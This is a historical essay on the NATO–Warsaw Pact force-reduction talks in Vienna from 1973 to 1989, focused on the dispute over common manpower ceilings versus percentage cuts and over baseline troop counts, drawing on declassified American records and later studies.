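# Manpower ceilings and the data dispute in the MBFR talks, 1973–1989

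## The Vienna talks and what they were meant to achieve

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, known in the West as MBFR, were negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on cutting the number of troops in Central Europe. NATO was the alliance of the United States, Canada and their European partners. The Warsaw Pact was the alliance of the Soviet Union and the communist states of Eastern Europe. The two sides met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 but never reached an agreement. One unresolved dispute was over how many soldiers the Pact already had in the region.

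### Who took part, and where the cuts would apply

Nineteen states sent delegations, twelve from NATO and seven from the Warsaw Pact. Eleven were direct participants, meaning states with forces in the area whose troops a treaty would cut or limit. In the West these were the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg; in the East, the Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Denmark, Greece, Italy, Norway, Turkey, Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania attended as "special participants". These states would not sign any resulting agreement, according to Baroch's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* (1977), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. France stayed away, although it kept troops in West Germany.

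The reduction area, which NATO called the NATO Guidelines Area, consisted of West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The talks covered only soldiers stationed there, so they included Americans in Bavaria but not those in Texas.

Soviet territory lay outside the area on the same principle. The talks covered Central Europe, and the Soviet Union took part as a country with forces stationed there, much as the United States did. The arrangement was formally equal, but geography favored the Soviet Union. A Soviet division that left East Germany would go home by land, a few hundred miles away, while an American division would have to recross an ocean (Baroch puts the distance at 3,200 miles). Western governments worried about this throughout the talks. They also disliked having a small zone with special rules, and in its guidelines for the talks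 NATO (1973) insisted that the area must extend beyond the two German states.

Hungary is harder to explain, because it had Soviet garrisons too and NATO had put it on the original list. In November 1972 the Western governments invited five Pact states, including Hungary, to exploratory talks. Moscow accepted the list for those talks, but the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately proposed a smaller "working body" of the states whose forces would shrink, and he left Hungary out. *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* reported this in January 1973 to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. It suggested a compromise in which Hungary would sit in the working body, but the question of whether cuts would apply there would stay open.

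Telephone transcripts in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* show Dobrynin telling Kissinger on 24 January that if the West insisted on including Hungary, Moscow would ask for Italy. The next day, six days before the delegations first met, Kissinger replied that Washington would agree if the Soviets wanted Hungary out of the working group. Dobrynin answered that Hungary was not really the problem, and the two men left the matter for Vienna.

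The delegations then argued about Hungary's status for three and a half months. Reuters, in *AUSTRIA* (1973), reported that the deadlock ended on 14 May, when a nine-minute plenary meeting approved a package that seated Hungary only as an observer. Western spokesmen called this a stopgap and said that NATO would keep pressing for Hungary's inclusion. British officials had suspected a private deal between Washington and Moscow from the start. In a briefing note for Kissinger's talk with Burke Trend, the British cabinet secretary, Sonnenfeldt (*Burke Trend*, 1973) advised Kissinger to complain about British hints of "US-Soviet shenanigans". The telephone calls of the previous week gave some grounds for the British suspicion.

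The boundary mattered because it took a large force out of the count. Baroch put the Soviet troops in Hungary at some 40,000, in four divisions. American diplomats in Budapest later put them at 62,000 (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Embassy in Hungary to the Department of State*). A Hungarian official told the diplomats that the troops were there because of the 1956 uprising, which Soviet forces had crushed, and not for military reasons. If Moscow already saw its garrison that way in 1973, it had a motive for keeping Hungary out that had little to do with NATO. The evidence for this is indirect, but it fits an American assessment from August 1970 that Soviet leaders had feared troop withdrawals might weaken the cohesion of their bloc (CIA, 1970).

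### Why each side came

NATO ministers proposed mutual force reductions at Reykjavik in June 1968, two months before Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and again in Rome in May 1970. Short histories sometimes trace the talks only as far back as the Moscow summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in May 1972. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the same records, the two leaders agreed there to hold two separate conferences, one on troops and one on European security more broadly.

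Part of the American motive was domestic. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, wanted to bring troops home from Europe. His main argument, according to Time, was that the country's NATO commitments cost $14 billion a year and damaged its balance of payments. In May 1971 he proposed halving the American force of 300,000 by the end of that year. The Senate rejected the proposal by 61 to 36, but the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *TROOPS IN EUROPE Senate refuses to force cut* (1971), reported that senators still broadly believed there should be some reduction.

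Nixon could reply that he had promised the allies in December 1970 that, if they made a similar effort, the United States would not reduce its forces in Europe except as part of reciprocal action by East and West. William Rogers, his secretary of state, described the allies' warm reception of the pledge in a memorandum printed in *MBFR and the Conference on European Security, December 1970–December 1971*, a chapter of the State Department's records. With a negotiation, the administration could point to a way of seeking reciprocal cuts. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, argued against Mansfield in an article that appeared in the Congressional Record, saying it would be "highly irresponsible" to cut forces just when the Soviets were offering to negotiate a mutual withdrawal.

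Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, describes the talks as an argument for delay, since there was no reason to withdraw troops for nothing if the West could trade them for a Soviet withdrawal. She adds that Washington used the same reasoning on allied governments whose voters wanted smaller defence budgets. According to the assessment in the CIA files, the Europeans likewise hoped that the prospect of talks would delay American withdrawals, or at least that the West could trade those withdrawals for Soviet ones. For these purposes, the West gained something from holding the talks even if they produced no treaty.

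The other Western motive concerned détente, the easing of relations between the blocs in the early 1970s. West Germany had signed treaties with its eastern neighbours, the four occupying powers had reached an agreement on Berlin, and the United States and the Soviet Union had limited some of their nuclear weapons. None of these agreements reduced the armies in central Europe. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, called MBFR "a proving ground for detente", and Brady accepts that the West wanted to find out whether Moscow's interest in better relations extended to cutting its tanks and divisions. West European governments also feared that the two superpowers would settle European security without them, and a negotiation between alliances let them take part.

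Moscow mainly wanted the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), where it hoped to win, among other things, recognition of Europe's existing borders. According to Brady, the West made the troop talks a condition of attending, and the East merely agreed to "go along" with them. American records support this account. In his January 1973 memorandum, Sonnenfeldt reminded Kissinger of the understanding reached in Moscow that preparations for the CSCE would begin in November 1972 if the Soviets guaranteed a start to MBFR on 31 January. He proposed slowing the CSCE if the Soviets stalled on MBFR. In public, the NATO ministers denied any such trade. Their December 1972 communiqué, printed in *Opening Negotiations, December 1972–July 1973*, called it "inappropriate to establish formal and specific links" between the negotiations.

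The word "price" leaves out Brezhnev's own calls for troop reductions in Central Europe, which he made in the spring of 1971, a year before the summit, at a party congress in Moscow and then in a speech in Tbilisi. Harriman had these offers in mind, and another speaker in the Congressional Record cited Brezhnev's call as a reason to prefer negotiated cuts to Mansfield's. So the Soviet leader helped to defeat a proposal that would have removed half of the American troops in Europe without any concession from him. It is hard to be sure why, but the offers may themselves have been a bid for the CSCE. In March 1971 Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger that if the Soviets really wanted their conference, their most effective tactic would be to respond on force reductions. If so, Brady's account would still largely hold.

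The two conferences then proceeded separately. In June 1973 the British foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, corrected a member of Parliament who had confused them. Hansard's *European security and co-operation* records him telling the House that the security conference would hold little, if any, discussion of arms reductions. The CSCE ended with a summit in Helsinki in the summer of 1975. After that, the West could no longer withhold what the East had wanted, and Moscow's reasons for staying in Vienna had to come from the troop talks themselves. Brady writes that neither side had arrived with a clear strategy and that nobody involved in the preparations had expected early or significant cuts.

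### The quarrel over "balanced"

NATO's name for the talks included the word "balanced". The Soviet Union objected because the word presupposed larger cuts by the Warsaw Pact than by NATO, according to *M.F.R. talks begin* (1973), a report on the opening in the New Zealand newspaper Press. The West gave way, and the official title became "negotiations on mutual reduction of forces and armaments and associated measures in central Europe". Washington and Moscow used nearly identical wording in a joint communiqué of June 1973, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that month.

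Baroch counts NATO's agreement to drop the word "balanced" as a real concession, along with its concession on Hungary. That seems too strong, because NATO's policy stayed the same. Western diplomats went on saying "MBFR", and a draft of the alliance's negotiating guidelines (NATO, 1973) still aimed for a "balanced outcome" that would leave every member as secure as before with fewer forces in Central Europe.

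The Soviet objection to the word "balanced" was substantive. Western governments believed that the Pact had roughly 150,000 more ground soldiers in the area than NATO did, and more than twice as many tanks and guns. For them, a balanced result therefore meant that the two sides would end up with equal forces, which required the East to cut more. Soviet negotiators replied that the forces were already in balance. They spoke of "equal security" and wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage. As early as December 1970, Rogers had noted that the Pact's statements on troop cuts contained no reference to balance.

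Each position depended on a claim about the starting numbers. If the two sides were already equal, the Western demand for larger Eastern cuts was an attempt to gain an advantage, but if the East had more troops, cuts by equal percentages would preserve its lead by treaty.

### Unit of account, baseline and ceiling

A treaty that limits forces needs a unit of account, the thing it counts. In Vienna this was mainly the soldier, though some proposals also included tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons. The treaty may also need a baseline, an agreed count of each side's forces before any cuts. A ceiling is the most a side may keep afterwards. The West wanted a common collective ceiling, an equal limit of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance as a whole.

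Suppose two towns that share a lake agree to limit themselves to 8 fishing boats each. Both accept that the south town has 9 boats now. The north town says it also has 9, but the south town has watched the harbour and believes the number is 12. The north town must therefore scrap one boat by its own count, or four by the south town's. If it really has 12 and scraps one, it keeps 11 against the south town's 8. If it really has 9 and scraps four, it is left with 5. Although the towns agree on the ceiling, either could lose badly by accepting the other's starting count.

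### The talks in outline

The main dates, those between November 1973 and 1980 largely as Brady gives them, are these:

- 31 January 1973: Preparatory talks open in Vienna.
- 14 May 1973: The delegations agree to seat Hungary as an observer.
- 30 October 1973: The formal negotiations open.
- November 1973: Each side presents its first proposal.
- December 1975: The West offers to withdraw some American nuclear weapons as well as troops.
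- June 1976: The East presents figures for its own forces for the first time.
- June 1978: The East accepts the principle of a common collective ceiling.
- 20 December 1979: The West proposes a smaller and simpler first agreement.
- 13 November 1980: The East proposes a three-year collective freeze on the forces of each side.
- 2 February 1989: The talks end without an agreement.

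## How the proposed ceilings worked

Within a month of the start of formal talks, each side had a detailed plan based on its idea of a fair outcome. The Western plan depended much more on knowing how many soldiers the other side had at the start, which helps explain why the West insisted on an agreed count and the East saw no need for one.

### The proposals of November 1973

The East made the first proposal, submitting a draft treaty on 8 November. *MBFR* (Hess, 1978), a master's paper by a US Army major, sets out its schedule. Each alliance would begin by removing 20,000 men, with every country contributing in proportion to its forces in the area. In 1976 each of the eleven direct participants would cut its forces by 5 percent, and in 1977 by a further 10 percent. The draft covered air forces and nuclear delivery units as well as ground troops. The cuts would remove whole units, along with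 their weapons. Foreign units would return home, while West Germany, Poland and the other countries inside the area would have to disband theirs. Once the cuts had begun, no country could enlarge its forces there.

The proposed cuts were 20,000 men, then 5 percent, then 10 percent. Brady gives the total as about 17 percent, as does Hopmann (1978) in *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR*, while Hess has "roughly 16 percent". The difference probably comes from compounding. The CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974) put ground and air forces together at 987,000 for NATO and 1,160,000 for the Pact, so 20,000 men were 2.0 percent of NATO's forces and 1.7 percent of the Pact's. Adding that to 5 and 10 gives about 17 percent, which is a reasonable short form for the whole cut. If each round applies only to the troops left after the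 previous one, the total is about 16 percent.

The Western plan followed on 22 November. It covered only ground troops and had two phases. Its text is in the State Department collection *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*. In the first phase, the United States would withdraw about 29,000 of its 193,000 soldiers in the area, and the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of five divisions, with 1,700 tanks and about 68,000 of its 460,000 soldiers. Each withdrawal was about 15 percent of the force, a figure easily confused with the Eastern one. In the second phase, both alliances would reduce to a common ceiling of about 700,000.

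The Western plan would first cut American and Soviet forces by an equal percentage, then set an equal ceiling for the two alliances. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept it. In August 1973 Kissinger told Lord Carrington, the British defence secretary, that no Soviet negotiator could persuade the Politburo to accept the first phase, because the Soviets would give up more than twice as many men as the Americans, along with their tanks, while the Americans gave up no equipment. In October the American intelligence agencies predicted that Moscow would also refuse a common ceiling as the goal of later talks. They thought it would probably settle for cuts of 10 to 15 percent in American and Soviet ground forces, plus some reduction in American nuclear weapons.

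The figure of 700,000 came from the size of NATO's own ground forces. NATO's *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973), which the allies agreed on 16 October, limited the cut in the alliance's ground troops to 10 percent and required the Warsaw Pact to come down to the resulting level. A 10 percent cut from NATO's 777,000 ground troops would leave 699,300.

### What each method would have left

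If a side starts with B troops, under a common ceiling C it must cut B − C and keeps C. Under a percentage cut p, it must cut pB and keeps (1 − p)B. The table applies both formulas to the ground troops that the West counted in November 1973, with C at 700,000 and p at 17 percent, and rounds the results to the nearest thousand.

| | East | West | Eastern lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops at the start | 925,000 | 777,000 | 148,000 |
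| Cut under the common ceiling | 225,000 | 77,000 | |
| Troops left | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Cut under 17 percent | 157,000 | 132,000 | |
| Troops left | 768,000 | 645,000 | 123,000 |

Under the ceiling, the East would have removed almost three soldiers for each one the West removed, cutting its force by 24 percent while the West cut 10 percent. Under the Eastern plan for equal percentage cuts, the East would still have removed about 25,000 more soldiers than the West, which Hopmann takes as a sign that the Pact was willing to accept somewhat larger cuts than NATO. But the East would have kept its 19 percent advantage in troop numbers. NATO would also have lost 132,000 soldiers instead of 77,000, a cut well above its own limit of 10 percent.

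Speaking for NATO in July 1974, the Dutch ambassador, Quarles, objected that equal percentage cuts would "enshrine in an international agreement the present imbalance of ground forces" and could even increase the Eastern advantage. The table supports the first objection, since the ratio stays the same, but not the second, since the East's lead in soldiers shrinks. To support the second, Quarles would have needed a further military argument, perhaps that a defender needs a certain number of troops to hold a frontier however small the attacking army becomes.

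Most of the unequal cuts in the Western plan would have come in the second phase. After the American and Soviet withdrawals, the East would have had 857,000 ground troops and the West 748,000. The East would then have had to remove another 157,000 and the West another 48,000. Hopmann gives about 130,000 and 63,000 for the same phase of the same plan. He seems to have started from 1976 figures by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies, which put Eastern ground troops at 899,000 and Western ones at 792,000. His starting count for the East is 26,000 lower than the official Western count, so his Eastern cut is also about 26,000 lower.

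### Why the West needed the starting count more

Under any fixed ceiling, a side that turns out to have more soldiers than previously counted must remove all of the extra soldiers. Under a 17 percent cut, it must remove only 17 percent of them. An error of 100,000 in the Eastern count would therefore have changed the Eastern cut by 100,000 under the West's proposed ceiling and by 17,000 under the East's proposed percentage cut.

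Washington was unsure of Soviet troop numbers before it presented anything in Vienna. On 10 July 1973 Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that the figures were "turning to jelly". The CIA now believed that the Soviet Union had about 460,000 ground troops in the area, 70,000 more than the earlier estimate of 390,000, and thought that estimate might even be 120,000 too low.

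One option under study was a common ceiling on stationed forces alone, meaning troops serving outside their own country. According to the memorandum in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, the American cut under this option would have been 34,000. The Soviet cut rose from 83,000 on the old estimate to 153,000 on the new one. It grew by the full 70,000 soldiers that the CIA had added because the implied ceiling stayed at 307,000. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt thought such a lopsided demand made the proposal "ridiculous". Under a plain 15 percent reduction, the Soviet cut would have risen by only 10,500.

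Eight days later the interagency committee that Kissinger chaired settled on the mixed plan, in which each superpower would first make a 15 percent cut and the common ceiling would come afterwards. This made the opening cuts look more even, but it postponed the part of the plan that was most sensitive to the troop count. An American briefing published by the Office of the Historian, from the weeks when NATO was still debating the ceiling, gives the Pact's lead as about 100,000. By November the West was using 148,000. If the Western total was the same in both cases, the cut required of the East had grown by about 48,000 before the East had seen the proposal.

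Moscow may have expected smaller Eastern cuts than the 24 percent that the November figures required. On 2 August Kissinger told Dobrynin that the West would have to cut its forces by about 10 to 12 percent and the East might have to cut by about 14 percent, which he called "not a big gap". The transcript is incomplete, and the two men were not always clear about which forces they meant, so Kissinger may not have been describing the final ceiling. A week later Dobrynin told him that the end figure mattered more to the Soviet Union than the percentage, and asked what it would be. Kissinger said he would have to let him know.

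A small percentage cut can be hard to verify. Dobrynin had been suggesting that American and Soviet forces each be cut by 5 percent. When Kissinger discussed this with Carrington, Sonnenfeldt said that the inspectors' margin of error might be larger than the cut. Five percent of the Soviet force was 23,000 men, and the American estimate of that force had just changed by three times as much, so the West might not have been able to tell whether the cut had happened.

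The East regarded the alliances as already equal, so it held that they could reduce their forces without agreeing on figures. According to Brady, its negotiators treated the data discrepancy as a Western device for delaying serious talks. The East's position was reasonable as far as the size of the cuts was concerned. Each side could have cut its own count by 17 percent, and even a large error in that count would have made a fairly small difference to the number of men removed.

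The Eastern method made the starting count less important for calculating reductions, but a lasting limit would still have required an agreed count. The Eastern draft also forbade any later increase, and nobody could have checked compliance without knowing how many troops remained. Western negotiators gave this as their second reason for wanting agreed figures.

### The Eastern concession of June 1978

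In April 1978 the West made its plan easier to accept. Hess reports that the West stopped insisting that the Soviet Union withdraw one complete tank army, and asked it to withdraw 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks from units anywhere in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The West also offered to specify the cuts that Britain, Canada, West Germany and the Benelux countries would make in the second phase if the East accepted equal ceilings.

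In June the East agreed to a goal of 700,000 ground troops on each side. Brady writes that in return the East required the West to accept its figures for the Pact's forces. The East had declared 805,000 ground troops in 1976, while Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher.

On the Eastern figures, the ceiling required a smaller cut from the Pact than its own 1973 plan. Going from 805,000 to 700,000 men meant removing 105,000, while the plan's 17 percent cut would have removed about 137,000. Brady aptly counts the East's abandonment of equal percentages among several Eastern concessions "in principle", since it would have let the East keep more soldiers. Hess, writing two months later, was unsure whether Leonid Brezhnev was serious about unequal cuts or was offering something small in Vienna to get something larger in the talks on strategic nuclear weapons.

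Accepting the condition would have carried a risk for the West. If the East had more soldiers than it declared, it would have finished above the ceiling by the full undeclared number. If that number was 150,000, the Pact would have kept 850,000 ground troops under a treaty that allowed 700,000, while NATO came down to 700,000. Under a 17 percent cut, only 17 percent of the undeclared number, or about 25,000 men, would have escaped reduction.

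If the Eastern figures were accurate, a cut calculated from the Western estimate would have taken the Pact about 150,000 men below the ceiling. After June 1978 the two sides agreed on the ceiling, so nearly all of their disagreement over the size of the Eastern cut came from their different counts of how many men the Pact already had.

### One limit for an alliance, or one for each country

The Western proposal for collective ceilings raised an issue separate from the troop count. A collective ceiling limits only an alliance's total. If the Netherlands cut 10,000 soldiers to save money, West Germany could add 10,000 and NATO would still be at its limit. Under national ceilings, West Germany would already be at its own limit, so NATO's total would fall.

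The Eastern draft of 1973 would have created national ceilings by requiring every country to cut its forces by the same percentage and barring any later increase. These rules affected West Germany most because its whole territory lay inside the reduction area, whereas most of the American and Soviet armies were elsewhere. According to an American intelligence memorandum of December 1973, in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, West German forces would take about 47 percent of all NATO's cuts. The army would lose more than 50,000 men and might then face a permanent limit of about 270,000. A Pentagon memorandum put the total West German loss at 75,000 and noted that these units would cease to exist, while the Soviet units would only go home.

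The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia had fought Germany within living memory, and limiting the West German army was one of their main aims in Vienna. They were also considering how each member's share of NATO's forces might change. Brady notes that Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States were all under pressure to reduce their forces in the early 1970s, and that only West Germany seemed able to replace them. A collective ceiling would have allowed it to do so.

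Hopmann calculates how large West Germany's share of NATO's troops in the area could become under the combined ceiling of 900,000 ground and air troops. West Germany had 462,000 such troops in 1976. If its allies made all the cuts, it would supply 51 percent of the total. If France then withdrew its 60,000 soldiers and West Germany replaced them, the share would approach 60 percent. This was a theoretical possibility, not a West German plan. Hopmann adds that some of West Germany's NATO neighbours, and many officials in Bonn, would also have disliked such a result.

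Bonn nevertheless refused national ceilings outright. It feared that an ally would cut its forces for domestic reasons and that a national ceiling would stop West Germany from filling the gap. French troops increased this risk because they counted towards the Western total but France would not be bound by the treaty. The West Germans also objected to any limit that singled them out or gave Moscow a say in how Western Europe organised its defence. A future joint European force, for instance, would be hard to fit under separate national limits. The Dutch and Belgians cared less about this and did not want a hypothetical European army to delay an agreement.

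Some West Germans wanted a treaty to bind them. Kissinger told his staff in November 1973 that Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, hoped for a firm commitment to a second phase because it would help him resist cuts at home. Leber could then say that West Germany had agreed to reduce only jointly with others, and that reducing alone would break the agreement.

President Nixon's instructions of January 1974 made an exception to the Western position on collective ceilings by allowing separate limits on American and Soviet forces only. After the first phase, these limits would have been about 164,000 American and 392,000 Soviet ground troops. The West was asking to limit the largest army in the East while refusing a limit on the largest army in the West. It justified this on geographic grounds, because Soviet reinforcements could return by land. But the exception made it harder for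 Western negotiators to present collective ceilings as a general principle.

Under the Western plan, Soviet troops would leave first, and West Germany's obligations would depend on a second negotiation that might never succeed. The East therefore wanted every country's cuts settled before anyone signed. In February 1976 it agreed that only American and Soviet troops need leave in the first phase, but it still wanted all the cuts settled in advance. Hopmann found that some West European governments also worried about the gap between the phases. They wanted to reduce their own armies and feared that Washington would lose interest once it had brought some troops home.

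There were early signs that the two sides could compromise on national limits. The CIA reported in August 1974 that Pact negotiators had hinted they might accept one total for each alliance. In March 1979, West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt suggested that no country should provide more than half of its alliance's troops in the area. This rule would restrain West Germany without naming it, and would also apply to the Soviet Union.

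Under a ceiling of 900,000, the rule would have limited any one country to 450,000 ground and air troops. By the institute's figures for 1976, West Germany was 12,000 over that limit and the Soviet Union 65,000 over. The Soviet excess was slightly smaller than the withdrawal the West had requested since 1973, so the rule would have required no more of Moscow than the West already wanted. West Germany would have had to cut very few troops, but it could no longer have replaced departing allied troops without limit.

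In July 1980 the East proposed its own version of the 50 percent rule, but the proposal still required each country to cut roughly in proportion to its forces in the area. In November it proposed a temporary freeze on each alliance's total. Brady concluded that the East had apparently dropped national ceilings.

NATO wrote the collective principle into a draft treaty in June 1982. Under NATO's *MBFR* (1982), the American and Soviet cuts would have fixed sizes, and each alliance would divide the rest among its members. Every country with major formations in the area would have to take "a significant share". The Western governments would publish their own division of the cuts when they signed but keep it out of the treaty, so that it would not create national obligations towards the East. The figures of 700,000 and 900,000 were still in square brackets, with "approximately" in front of them.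 NATO told its negotiators that exact numbers would follow once the two sides had settled the data question.

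## Why soldiers were the unit and what a head count left out

In Vienna, the West demanded equal numbers of soldiers on both sides. Its own officials knew that this was a rough measure of military strength, but they used it for political as well as military reasons. In 1975 they tried to make up for part of what it left out by offering to withdraw nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union withdrew tanks.

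### The case for counting soldiers

The CIA's *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions Between NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (1970) called manpower "an obvious common denominator" because the two alliances organised their units differently and their equipment was hard to compare. James (1986), in *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, accepts this point and adds that soldiers are fairly comparable while tanks and aircraft vary widely. In Washington, however, the political question was how many American troops would stay in Europe, and James describes the focus on manpower as a direct response to Mansfield's amendment of May 1971. That does not quite fit the dates, since the CIA paper appeared nine months before the amendment. Congress may still have influenced the choice, because Mansfield had been submitting resolutions since 1966.

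West European governments valued American troops mainly as a sign that the United States would fight for them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The CIA thought these governments might care more about keeping the American force stable than about its exact size. They hoped for a ceiling on Soviet forces and, in effect, a minimum for American ones. A treaty on tanks alone would have done little for them, because the Senate could have brought soldiers home without breaking it.

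Equal numbers were also easy to explain. In August 1973 Lord Carrington told Kissinger that he would rather compare combat effectiveness than numbers of men. "We need a formula," Kissinger replied, according to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*. In his experience, he said, haggling with Moscow became an endurance test, and it was better to get the Soviets to accept a general theory first. Sonnenfeldt summed up the disagreement by saying that the British wanted a ceiling defined as "combat capacity", while the Americans wanted numbers they considered equivalent.

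A head count also drew attention to the Soviet Union. A mid-1970s American briefing paper in the Ford Library put the national forces of the two sides in Central Europe at about the same size. Most of the East's lead came from Soviet troops stationed there, whose number had grown by about 100,000 in eight years.

### What the alternatives would have involved

The size of the Eastern lead depended heavily on what one counted. The table uses CIA figures from August 1970, which include French forces on the Western side and predate the 1973 upward revision of Soviet troop numbers.

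| Unit | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 820,000 | 750,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Troops serving in divisions | 434,000 | 347,000 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Active divisions | 56 | 25⅓ | 2.2 to 1 |
| Tanks | 13,797 | 6,343 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Artillery, including rocket launchers | 5,155 | 1,745 | 3.0 to 1 |

The West chose to count soldiers, the measure on which its complaint looked weakest, but this also kept its demand reasonable. On these figures, parity in troops required the Pact to remove 70,000 men, or 9 percent of its force, while parity in tanks would have required it to remove about 7,450 tanks, or 54 percent.

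The CIA analysts considered Soviet tank superiority by far the most important imbalance on the ground. An agreement that ignored it, they wrote, would have limited military value for NATO. But they saw little gain in equal percentage cuts, and NATO had too few tanks to offer in exchange for much larger Soviet cuts. A limit on tanks might also have prevented NATO from adding tanks or anti-tank weapons that it might well have wanted.

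Whole divisions were another possible unit, easy to identify but not alike. Dividing the troops in the table by the number of divisions gives about 13,700 men for a NATO division and 7,750 for a Pact one, partly because the Pact kept many of its divisions below full strength. If each side had withdrawn the same number of average divisions, NATO would have lost almost twice as many men. The CIA thought general cuts might suit NATO better, because more of its soldiers worked in supply and support. NATO would lose more fighting strength if a treaty specified combat units more precisely.

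NATO planners also considered combining cuts in different kinds of forces. In June 1971 NATO staff listed an American study with separate models for ground forces, aircraft, tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in a regional war) and a "mixed package". The CIA paper had already explained why a mixture was attractive. The West wanted unequal cuts in tanks, and its main strengths, nuclear weapons and naval forces, might be all it could offer in return.

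The same analysts concluded that cuts in manpower alone "may be the least risky for NATO". They also thought that freezing both sides' forces might be better than most schemes for reducing them. Limiting only manpower was a cautious choice, and nobody could have expected it to remove the Pact's advantage in armour.

The Western plan of 1973 covered equipment as well as soldiers. NATO wanted the Pact to withdraw major units with their equipment, while NATO countries would keep some freedom over the form of their own cuts. Kissinger joked about the proposed trade, a Soviet tank army for 29,000 American soldiers, at a meeting of his interagency committee in August 1974. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* record him wondering why Moscow had not quickly accepted the offer of "29,000 'cooks' for all those tanks".

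Even this plan would have changed the tank balance only slightly. On the 1970 figures, removing 1,700 tanks would have left the Pact with 1.9 tanks for each NATO tank, down from 2.2. The allies had agreed among themselves that a common ceiling did not mean parity in heavy weapons.

### Equipment and readiness

A ceiling on manpower counts a tank gunner and an army cook equally. It also leaves out training and how soon a unit could fight. Bowman (1985), an American air force officer, argues in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* that manpower was not the main cause of instability in Central Europe.

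The mobilisation estimates in the CIA paper support him. Thirty days after mobilisation began, America's allies would have been ahead on a head count, with 10 percent more men under arms than the whole Warsaw Pact, but they would have had only a third as many tanks. Readiness also varied within the Pact. Of its 29 East European divisions in the region, 11 were at low strength and would have needed reservists to fill them.

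The best reply to this objection is that a ceiling in Central Europe limits the troops already in place, who could attack at short notice. If fewer Soviet soldiers were stationed there, Moscow would have to bring in more from home before a large offensive, and NATO would have a better chance of noticing. James, although he opposed the talks, lists this as one of the benefits the West expected. Even if the number of soldiers is a poor measure of total military power, a ceiling can still limit the units that would attack first, because their tanks need crews.

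*The Soviet Attitude to Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1972), a British assessment circulated as a NATO paper before the talks began, found that the Soviets already needed reinforcements from the Soviet Union for an all-out offensive. A troop cut would therefore have increased the number of reinforcements they needed, and probably NATO's warning time.

How much time NATO gained would have depended on what happened to the tanks. If Soviet soldiers went home but left their tanks in East German depots, the crews could return by air and collect them. James criticises NATO's later proposals for failing to forbid such storage. Asking for a ban would have been awkward for NATO, because it wanted to keep American heavy equipment in Western Europe for the same purpose. The warning-time argument is fairly convincing for the Western plan of 1973, under which a Soviet tank army would leave with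 its tanks, but much less so for a cut in soldiers alone.

### The journey back

The geographical objection to troop cuts was that withdrawn Soviet soldiers could return by land, while American soldiers would have to cross an ocean. James adds that the sea routes were vulnerable and that the United States already needed its transport aircraft for other missions.

Preparation as well as distance would delay American reinforcements. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could assemble its full force of about 1.3 million men for the region in some three weeks, while American reserve divisions would not arrive for at least 120 days. They would spend 14 weeks of that time in the United States while the army recalled, equipped and trained them. A division withdrawn from Germany could return much sooner if the army kept it at full readiness. James doubted that Congress would pay for this and thought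 it might disband the division instead.

Western planners had several answers. They asked the Soviet Union to withdraw more than twice as many soldiers as the United States. With tanks and other heavy equipment stored in Europe, the United States would mainly have to fly soldiers back. NATO also agreed to study requirements that the Soviet Union disband the units it withdrew, put them in reserve, or keep them out of its western military districts. The last requirement would have increased the distance Soviet units had to travel to return.

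Another answer was that a treaty could make it easier to detect Soviet troops returning. The CIA analysts thought early and definite warning might be an agreement's most important contribution on reinforcement. They had in mind observers, notice of manoeuvres and limits on the right to bring troops back. James replies that warning is useful only if governments act on it. In a crisis, West European leaders might hesitate to call in American troops if doing so meant breaking the treaty on ambiguous evidence. Better inspection would only partly meet this serious objection.

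Geography was a reason to be careful about any withdrawal, but it did not make soldiers the wrong unit. James himself notes that heavy equipment would be far harder to move back across the Atlantic than men, so an agreement that sent American tanks home would have made the problem worse. Congress might also have withdrawn the troops anyway, leaving them just as far away with no Soviet reduction in return.

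### The troops needed to hold the front

An equal ceiling might still have left one side less secure than the other. NATO planned to defend West Germany close to its eastern border, so it had to cover the whole front. An attacker could leave some sectors thinly held and concentrate its troops in others.

Suppose each side has 30 divisions and the front has ten sectors. The defender puts three divisions in each sector. The attacker puts twelve in one sector and two in each of the other nine. The attacker then outnumbers the defender four to one in that one sector, although the totals are equal. The defender needs reserves to meet such an attack, and a force already too small for its front cannot hold any back.

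James applies the argument to NATO in 1986. The alliance's central front was about 450 miles long, and a heavy American division was expected to hold 15 miles of it. NATO therefore needed 30 divisions on the line, and its doctrine called for another 15 in reserve. It had 26 divisions, counting three French ones, plus nine separate brigades and regiments. If all 26 divisions had stood on the line, each would have covered about 17 miles. A 10 percent cut in divisions would have raised this to 19 miles, still with no divisions in reserve.

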